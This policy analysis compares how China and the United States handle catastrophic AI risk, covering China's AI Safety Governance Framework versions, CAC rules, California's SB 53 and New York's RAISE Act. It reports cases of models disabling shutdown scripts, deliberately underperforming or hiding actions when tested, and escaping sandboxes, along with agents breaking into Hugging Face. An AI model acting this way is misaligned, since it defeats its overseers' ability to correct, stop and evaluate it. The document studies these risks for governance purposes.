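The Chinese government made its first clear statement on human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, when it asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control and warned of misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. MIRI attributes the Initiative to the foreign ministry, but Xi said in Shanghai that he had proposed it himself, which gives it a higher rank. MIRI quotes the Initiative's passages on governance technology and an international institution but omits the line about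 human control, so its selection may understate China's record.

China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had been blunter that July. He told the Security Council that the world must keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Three years later Xi also compared AI to a horse, but to a "fine steed" that "gallops with both speed and stability". Zhang's speech placed no duty on Chinese developers, and few people outside the UN would have noticed if his government had dropped the subject afterwards.

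In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, called for a global AI governance framework "as soon as possible". The foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan repeats China's wish for a widely recognised safety framework, but safety governance is one of its 13 points, and most of the others promote infrastructure, data, open innovation and help for developing countries. Li's "governance" covers all of these subjects. MIRI presents his sentence as a sign that China wants to coordinate on the dangers of AI. Li may well want that, but his call for governance could equally refer to technical standards or access to chips.

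### The regulator in 2026

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), unlike the country's diplomats, can set conditions for doing business in China. In May 2026 it issued a policy on AI agents together with the state's economic planners and the industry ministry. The policy listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Developers were to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users were to keep the final decision. The phrase fits an agent that wipes a company's files better than one that nobody can stop. The safeguards still overlap, because an operator who cannot interrupt an agent in an office has little chance of interrupting a more capable one.

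The CAC's language changed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that frontier models needed particular vigilance because they could escape sandboxes (sealed test environments), evade safety limits and attack real systems, which closely matches what happened in July. AI Safety in China reported on September 10 that the CAC had flagged the risks of AI in biology as well as loss of control. Adding questions about bioweapons to its filing procedure, as Ng suggested in 2024 that it could, would show that the CAC was prepared to act.

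Wang's warning also matters because it was about AI models in general, whereas the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, writing two weeks later, focused on the danger from American models. A government that fully shared Chen's fear could conclude that it needed its own model like Mythos.

### Three versions of the Framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the best record of how Chinese thinking has changed, because the committee has rewritten it every September since 2024. The official release notice on Xinhua's website, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), credits the third version to specialist bodies, research institutes and companies working under the CAC's guidance. These include the CAC's own centre for data and technology, so the text is closer to the regulator's views than a paper by outside scholars would be.

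The table compares the three versions. Its entry on weapons in the 2026 text relies partly on a South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, which finds that the new version includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate.

| Subject | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future risk that AI copies itself, gathers resources and seeks power | Human control heads the principles for trustworthy AI | One of five governing principles, with reported cases |
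| CBRN weapons | AI could help non-experts make them | Terrorists could learn about them through AI that retrieves documents | All American catastrophic risks, according to OhmyNews; also autonomous cyber weapons |
| Open models | Flaws in a base model pass to models built on it | Criminals can also train malicious models more easily | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
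| Deception of testers | No separate entry | No separate entry | Models hide abilities and conceal what they did |
| Recursive self-improvement | No separate entry | No separate entry | A trend that calls for "attention and vigilance" |
| Main countermeasures | Secure development, better data, evaluation and monitoring | Removal of weapons data from training, circuit breakers, risk grading | Limits on agents' permissions, human approval of risky actions, supervised trials |

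In the 2024 version, TC260 listed loss of control last among the ethical risks and described it as something that might happen one day. In the 2026 version, TC260 treats much of the same behaviour as a defect of existing models and groups it with invented facts. According to TC260, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators or refuse a user's instructions in order to finish a task.

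A box in the text describes cases from industry reports. One model was ordered to shut down but kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models also broke out of isolated environments and entered real systems to raise their test scores. This last case matches the Hugging Face attack, though TC260 does not name a company. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests less reliable.

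China's own approach relies heavily on testing, which is a weakness if models can recognise evaluations, because a good result may show only that a model behaved well while being tested. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on China National Radio's website, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technology centre acknowledged that China also still lacked routine professional tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These problems are simpler than that of a model pretending to be weak.

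In the preface, TC260 warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors, and writes that models already show a "self-accelerating" trend. MIRI quotes the passage fairly, but TC260 attaches no countermeasure to the warning there. In the opening statement of principles, TC260 also offers to study shared norms for "catastrophic risks", a phrase it could easily have left out, but the offer doesn't commit anyone to following those norms.

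On open models, the first two versions dealt mainly with flaws that spread from one model to the next and with criminals who train malicious versions. Sheehan and Singer called the second version's remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to better assessment of how flaws spread. By 2026 TC260 had stated the central problem, which is that users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer cannot control the copies. In the same paragraph, it criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules. That complaint is reasonable, and it also favours Chinese companies over their main American competitors.

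Keyword searches mislead here as well. In the 2025 version, TC260 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The phrase means that the state could lose control of dangerous knowledge, which is a misuse problem, but a search for "loss of control" would count it as a warning about AI escaping its operators.

Sheehan and Singer also judged that the Framework was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, even though it comes with an official English translation. One reason was that TC260 had released the second version at China's domestic cybersecurity week and not at the United Nations a week later. The third version also came out at cybersecurity week, but Xi was about to visit Washington for talks that would cover AI, so foreign readers may have mattered more this time. Still, the long appendix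 on managing agents is hard to explain as diplomacy, because it gives instructions to people who run computer systems. As OhmyNews describes it, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve its risky operations, and the operator should withdraw its credentials when the agent is retired.

The Framework is guidance, not compulsory law, as a state television presenter pointed out in an interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The presenter asked how companies would come to follow it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, answered that regulators could use it as a standard and that companies that followed it would gain their customers' trust. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) carries English excerpts of the same interview, so the two reports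 are not independent evidence.

Wen's yardstick puts real pressure on companies in China, which need the regulator's goodwill to launch a product, but the regulator can choose which parts of the yardstick to use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not hurry to write more binding law and kept its influence through TC260's annual updates. That has begun to change for agents. By September 2026, China was drafting a mandatory safety standard for them.

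### Where catastrophic risk ranks lower

The clearest evidence that Chinese institutions put other risks first comes from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank and testing body. In November 2025 it published a report ranking AI risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the underlying technology is. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the report rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries a medium priority, because the harm is fairly small but likely. It rated loss of control, together with AI becoming self-aware, "medium-low", because CAICT thought the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon.

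An unlikely risk can still deserve attention if the harm is large enough. If loss of control would do a million times as much damage as a data leak and were a thousand times less likely, its expected damage (the damage multiplied by its probability) would still be a thousand times greater. CAICT's better argument is that regulators can address data leaks from chatbots today, while rules for a system that does not exist yet may prove useless. That is a reason to study loss of control before regulating it, and CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

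The ranking is also older than the July 2026 attack. Even before the attack, on February 10, 2026, CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for models. According to AI Safety in China, the additions included deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT could test for these risks and still think others more urgent, so the new tests don't invalidate the ranking. But it would be wrong to quote "medium-low" as CAICT's settled view at the end of 2026.

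CAICT's report does not discuss CBRN weapons, although its president had spoken publicly about their importance. The report gives much more space to hacking. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and found that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. It rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk. Chinese and American officials have both paid the most attention to the catastrophic risk that testers can measure most easily.

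The arms control white paper that the State Council's information office published on November 27, 2025, is similarly narrow. It describes the risks of combining AI with dual-use (civilian and military) chemicals as "increasingly prominent". Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters do not mention dangers from AI, though it asks for weapon systems to stay under human control. In the view of the newsletter AI Safety in China, the white paper was the first policy document directly from the central government to single out chemical risks from AI. The newsletter suggests that it may have focused on chemicals because China wanted to publicize a workshop on AI that it had just helped to run with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. If so, the mention of chemicals may reflect that event more than an assessment of which weapons matter most.

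The same month in 2025, experts at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, paid more attention to catastrophic AI risk than political leaders did. An expert committee there published a report that discussed loss of control, CBRN misuse and threats to "even human survival". The committee proposed international emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and stopping the use of a model. According to AI Safety in China, the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

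Much of the writing on AI *anquan* concerns content and social stability. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values. AI Safety in China reported that the first national standards on AI security covered only present harms. OhmyNews found that the third Framework covers cognitive warfare, illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, personalised feeds that cut users off from other views, and limits on carbon emissions. Appendix 3, on trustworthy AI, includes a right not to be forced to take sides. The OhmyNews commentary concludes that for China, AI risk means technology escaping the order of state and society. This fits most of the list but is too simple, because TC260 now also describes in some detail how technology could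 escape its operators' control.

### A settled concern, or one item among many

The Chinese government's statements can be read as showing either that catastrophic risk has become a settled concern of the state or that it is one of many items officials routinely list when they discuss AI. How much weight each reading deserves depends on who mentions the risk, how often, and how precisely.

The seniority of those raising the concern supports the view that it is settled, at least for human control. Xi has raised it himself, and it has remained in state documents since 2023. By 2026 he was also using the phrase "loss of control" in a speech that every Chinese official dealing with AI would have to read. Officials took up the speech at once. The first sentence of TC260's preface copies one of Xi's lines word for word, and its principle on preventing loss of control follows his sentence on monitoring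 and emergency response clause by clause. The day after the Framework appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to the same "inherent and secondary risks" as Xi, according to ETV Bharat.

TC260's principle and Guo's answer repeat wording from Xi's speech, so the number of times that wording appears is a poor measure of how worried Chinese authorities are. The repetitions show that officials regard the line as policy, but they add no new judgement about the danger.

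Catastrophic risk takes up little of the Framework, which supports the sceptical reading. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the second version. The third lists 28 by the end of its section on cyberattacks, and several more pages of risks follow. Only one of the 17 risks it calls inherent to the technology is about models that act against their operators. In state media, neither 新华网's release notice nor 央广网's longer summary mentions deception, catastrophic risk or models that escape from tests, though both include the stock assurance that AI should be controllable. A Chinese reader who relied on them would have thought the new Framework was mostly about data, supply chains and responsible companies.

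The precision of recent warnings is the strongest evidence that something has changed. Someone at TC260 had to read reports about altered shutdown scripts and decide that Chinese developers should know about them, whereas officials can repeat "safe, reliable and controllable" without thinking about AI. Xi's speech doesn't mention the scripts, so the drafters were not just copying him. Such detail is also recent. The first two versions in the table contain little on deception or self-improvement, and Wang Lihong warned about models leaving their sandboxes only in September 2026. There is less evidence of attention to weapons. TC260 has written about them since 2024, but the CAC raised biology two years later and the white paper named only chemicals.

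Neither reading implies that Chinese leaders would accept slower development. CNA reported that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but think that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain its risks. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. When heads of American companies proposed slowing down, an editorial in the state-run China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to keep the United States ahead. Xi's own metaphor of a horse that is both fast and steady also excludes a choice between speed and steadiness.

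The evidence to the end of 2026 is consistent with top leaders holding a settled principle that humans should control AI, and with regulators having a new, fairly well-informed worry about AI agents escaping control. It does not show that Xi has been told about models that hide their abilities, or that he would delay a Chinese model because of them. The next Party Congress, due in 2027, will offer a better indication, because a sentence in its report about AI escaping control would be much stronger evidence than another speech with the same phrase.

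## What the law of each country requires of developers

A developer can break laws on privacy, fraud or content without coming close to causing a catastrophe, so this section uses a hypothetical case to show what each country's law requires about catastrophic risk in particular. In this case, a large company has trained a new model and wants to release it next month. In the company's own tests, the model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen about as well as an expert could, and it hides some of what it is doing from its monitoring software.

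As of December 2026, Chinese regulators could block the release, but no rule clearly required anyone to test for either problem. California required the company to assess the model for catastrophic risk and publish a summary, but its frontier AI law did not let any official forbid the release.

### Registration and testing in China

China's main binding rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe it as a duty to register the model and pass a security assessment before deployment. A developer goes through roughly these steps:

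1. It works out whether the Measures apply. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and leave out research and in-house use.
2. It tests its training data and its model against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which dates from April 2025.
3. It submits the results to the provincial office of the CAC, which reviews them and sends the file on to the CAC in Beijing.
4. It launches the service once the CAC has accepted the filing, and keeps monitoring what the model produces.

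The standard is officially "recommended", but it supplies the concrete criteria for a compulsory assessment, so a developer that ignored it would have little chance of passing.

The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups: forbidden content, discrimination, unfair commercial conduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliable service. An earlier TC260 document from February 2024, translated by CSET, shows how the scoring works. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the developer's bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer. It must refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question. A model could meet all these targets without anyone asking it about pathogens or checking whether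 it evades monitoring.

Article 19 lets officials inspect a service and demand explanations of its training data and algorithms. Article 21 allows them to warn a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Fines come from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, conclude that these rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They think the rules could be extended, because Chinese regulators already require numerical test results before a launch. They recommend making tests for catastrophic risk compulsory too, but the CAC has not adopted this proposal.

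### Other Chinese rules on risk, agents and ethics

The highest-ranking Chinese text on AI risk is a clause added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. It calls for risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight of AI. AI Safety in China found that the clause introduced no new legal requirements. It can serve as a legal basis for later rules.

TC260's guide to emergencies in generative AI services, issued in September 2025, is more practical. It sorts incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering, into ten categories and four levels of severity, and gives providers steps for preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. But the guide is voluntary, and according to AI Safety in China it mentions frontier risks only briefly.

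Zhang and colleagues see stronger evidence in the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. One entry in a list is weak evidence for this, especially as a threat to AI *anquan* could equally mean a wave of false rumours.

Chinese regulators have moved faster on agents. In early 2026 the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments. The national network emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or production data, and central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. They didn't need an AI law to do this because the restrictions applied to the state's own bodies.

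TC260 followed with a 90-page report on agents. The report describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Most of the threats are everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the remedies include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The mandatory standard for agents that China was drafting in September could make some of these remedies compulsory.

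The ethics rules apply earlier, at the research stage. On April 2, 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies required universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. An earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit". Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. A committee could turn down a project because the model might help someone make a pathogen. However, the company runs the committee itself or hires an outside centre to do the review, and the main review happens before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

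### The export controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also requires exporters to register with the ministry before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad. The requirement took effect the same day, covers transfers already under way, and lasts until the revised catalogue is in force. The draft was open for comment until November 15. On December 3, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal.

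Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the weights or source code of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The figure for training compute is the same as in Biden's 2023 executive order. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four of the released models had more than two trillion parameters.

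China's list of banned technology exports is more closely related to catastrophic risk. Alex Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the list covers AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), this ban applies only to technology that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A separate biomedical item bans the export of gain-of-function methods, which give a pathogen new abilities.

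A commerce ministry spokesperson said China's planned AI export controls were meant to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft seems aimed at least as much at keeping Chinese technology under Chinese control. Akin notes that foreigners could use a restricted model over the internet without an export licence, but installing the same model on servers abroad would count as an export. Someone who wanted a model's help with a pathogen would need only online access.

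The controls are also lenient on open models. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, and the ministry plans automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI. AI Safety in China wrote in October that the controls were "not the end of open weight". A regulator worried mainly about bioweapons would be strictest about open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

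### China's missing AI law

China has no general law on AI. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a general promise to advance legislation for AI's sound development, as Geopolitechs (2025) reported. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued that the government had changed its approach rather than given up. AI Safety in China describes her view that the government might add AI provisions to existing laws, such as the road traffic law. In April 2026, one article in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a national AI law, and another argued that a systematic law was not advisable because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

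Scholars have written their own drafts of an AI law. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Zhang Linghan's group focused on risk levels and liability, and added whistleblower protections in a later version. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published a much shorter draft of 13 pages, which would ban the use of AI for terrorism and class some systems as high-risk because they could spread or act on a large scale. None of these drafts has legal effect. The Academy's proposed licences would give a regulator a clear ground for refusing the invented model, so quoting that draft as Chinese law would make China look considerably stricter than it is.

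### California and New York

The United States also had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026, but California has a statute specifically about catastrophic risk from AI.

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

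- by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The Act applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Chinese law has no equivalent requirement for internal models, although developers often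 use their most capable system internally for some time before releasing it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. They differ mainly in enforcement.

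| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
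| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety incidents | Not in the final version |

New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that legislators dropped compulsory outside audits from the bill. The original bill would also have allowed fines ten times as high as those in the final law.

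SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve independent private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain a defence in some lawsuits.

### The federal attempt to override the states

The White House has tried since December 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. Executive Order 14365 set up the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Zhang and colleagues write that overriding state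 AI laws generally requires an act of Congress, so SB 53 remains in force.

Pressure from the White House can still keep a bill from becoming law. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers above the 10²⁶ threshold. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

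Congress could override the states but has not agreed on how. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and RAISE.

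Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies can't follow 50 different ones. Doug Fiefia, the Utah bill's sponsor, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle issues such as fraud and children's safety. If Congress blocked state rules on catastrophic risk without passing strong ones of its own, the United States would lose most of its binding law on the subject.

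The November elections made that less likely. Democrats won both houses, and Trahan is rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trump could still veto the bill if the new Congress passes it.

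### The invented model in each system

The table shows who has a duty or a power regarding the company's model under China's Interim Measures and California's SB 53, assuming the company is large enough to meet every threshold.

| Question | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hear about the pathogen result? | Nobody specifically; the CAC receives an assessment that need not cover it (Article 17) | The public, in a summary no later than release (section 22757.12(c)) |
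| Who must hear that the model evaded its monitors? | Nobody specifically | Possibly the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days (section 22757.13(c)) |
| Who may test the model? | The developer; officials may also inspect the public service (Article 19) | The developer and any outsiders it chooses (section 22757.12(a)) |
| Who can stop the release? | The CAC, by refusing the filing (Article 17) or suspending the service (Article 21) | No state official |

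If the CAC learned about the pathogen result, it could easily find a reason to refuse the filing. Article 4 forbids content that endangers national security, which would cover instructions for a biological weapon. A clause about hiding from monitors would be harder to find, although the same article calls for services to be transparent and reliable. But the CAC might never learn of either problem, since its standard does not cover them. The company could also avoid the filing by keeping the model for its own use. If it only posted the weights for download, it could argue that it was not offering a service, though it might then have to register an export. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

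The pathogen result clearly falls within California's definition of catastrophic risk, but it isn't a "critical safety incident" because nobody has been harmed yet. The company doesn't have to report it urgently. It must assess the risk, apply the safeguards in its own framework and publish a summary, but it may leave out details to protect public safety.

Whether the company must report the evasion depends on what the test was for. Under SB 53, deception of the developer counts as an incident only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the testers were checking whether the model would deceive them, the company would not have to report it. If they were testing its knowledge of biology and it hid its work unprompted, the company probably would, although it makes that judgement first. Developers might stop looking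 for deception if they had to report every success to the state, but the exception also means that the most careful testers may have the least to report.

SB 53's other incident categories are narrow. Loss of control counts only when it causes death or bodily injury, and the July break-in at Hugging Face harmed computer systems. As the statute is worded, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents' escape from their test counted as deceiving the company.

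SB 53 does not stop the company from releasing the model anyway. If the company promised in its framework to hold back such a model, it could be fined up to $1 million for breaking that promise, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of a developer large enough to have these duties. The company could also change the framework first, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and SB 53 did not prevent that.

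Neither Trump's June order nor the White House Accord requires the company to do anything. To compel it, federal officials would have to use other powers, such as the export controls that the Center for American Progress says they applied to Mythos and Fable.

### Why counting rules misleads

At the national level, China has far more binding AI rules than the United States, but much of that lead comes from rules unrelated to catastrophic risk. For example, a regulation on AI companions, in force since July 15, 2026, bans virtual partners for minors. It also requires providers to get parental consent for users under 14 and to reach a guardian or emergency contact in cases such as suicidal thoughts. These duties address real harms, but they don't require anyone to check whether a model can help with pathogens.

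Counting state laws could reverse the ranking. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies, counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association has an interest in a high number because it wants Congress to replace state laws. Many of these laws cover chatbots, synthetic media and similar subjects, so the American total is no better than the Chinese one as a measure of attention to catastrophic risk.

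A more useful comparison is what each rule would require someone to do about the hypothetical model. By that measure, American states have paid more attention to catastrophic risk in their laws than China has, since SB 53 names both bioweapons and evasion of control and imposes duties related to them. China has more power to act, because a single agency, the CAC, can keep a service from being offered to the public. Which approach protects people better depends on whether the CAC would ask the right questions and whether American developers would hold back a model after publishing bad results.

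China could also close its gap faster than the United States, because it could add bioweapons to the filing procedure, as Ng suggested, without a new law. American regulators would probably need an act of Congress or a new state statute to gain the power to stop a release. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a report on critical safety incidents every year from January 2027, and the first should give an early indication of whether developers are reporting any.

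## The safety institutes of the two countries

If the company in the hypothetical case reported its pathogen result to an official, the official would need someone able to judge whether the test was sound. In the American government, the largest group of people with that skill works at CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, introduced itself in February 2025 as China's version of an AI safety institute. China also tests AI models, but bodies other than CnAISDA do the testing, so comparing only these two institutes would give the false impression that only the United States tests models.

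### Which Chinese body to compare with CAISI

CAISI tests models, writes technical guidance, serves as the AI industry's main contact in government and deals with similar institutes abroad. In China, several organisations divide this work. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two Beijing institutes test models, and a working group of TC260 writes standards. Developers deal mainly with the CAC, and CnAISDA talks to foreign institutes.

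The right Chinese counterpart to CAISI therefore depends on the question. CnAISDA is a reasonable choice for a meeting with CAISI's director. CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory are better places to learn what the Chinese government knows about deceptive models. No American institute has the CAC's power to keep a service off the market.

Some American testing takes place outside CAISI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models since April 2024 to learn how much they could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The tests take place in a top-secret setting, so few of the results are public. A comparison that counts all the Chinese testers but only CAISI on the American side is therefore unfair.

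### CAISI's founding and new mandate

The American and British governments announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The American one belongs to NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. Under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute, it tested a model with its British counterpart before the model's release, according to NIST. It was also the first chair of the international network of such institutes.

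The founding director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned soon after Trump returned to office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name but kept many of its core functions, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

The AI Action Plan changed CAISI's mandate more than the renaming did. In addition to testing for national security risks, CAISI was now to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. It was also to assess how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether rivals' systems have security flaws or spread foreign influence. Only part of this work concerns catastrophic risk. Counting downloads of a Chinese model, for example, mainly measures market share.

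CAISI's main advantage is its access to advanced models. Asia Society reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate theirs. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license models or block their release. But its testers can examine models in ways that customers can't. For a July 2026 report, they used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards (the filters around a model) switched off. Testing without the filters shows what a model could do for someone who got past them. Outsiders mostly don't know how often developers let CAISI test a model before release, or what the testers find.

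### Five reports on Chinese models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, one of them with the British institute.

| Published | Model | Ability compared with American models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak; American models answered 8% |
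| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0% on the Cybench hacking test; GPT-5 scored 73.5% | No results given |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | No results given |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Never refused to develop working attack code |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average; the best American models reached 28.5 | Did not prevent attempts at hacking |

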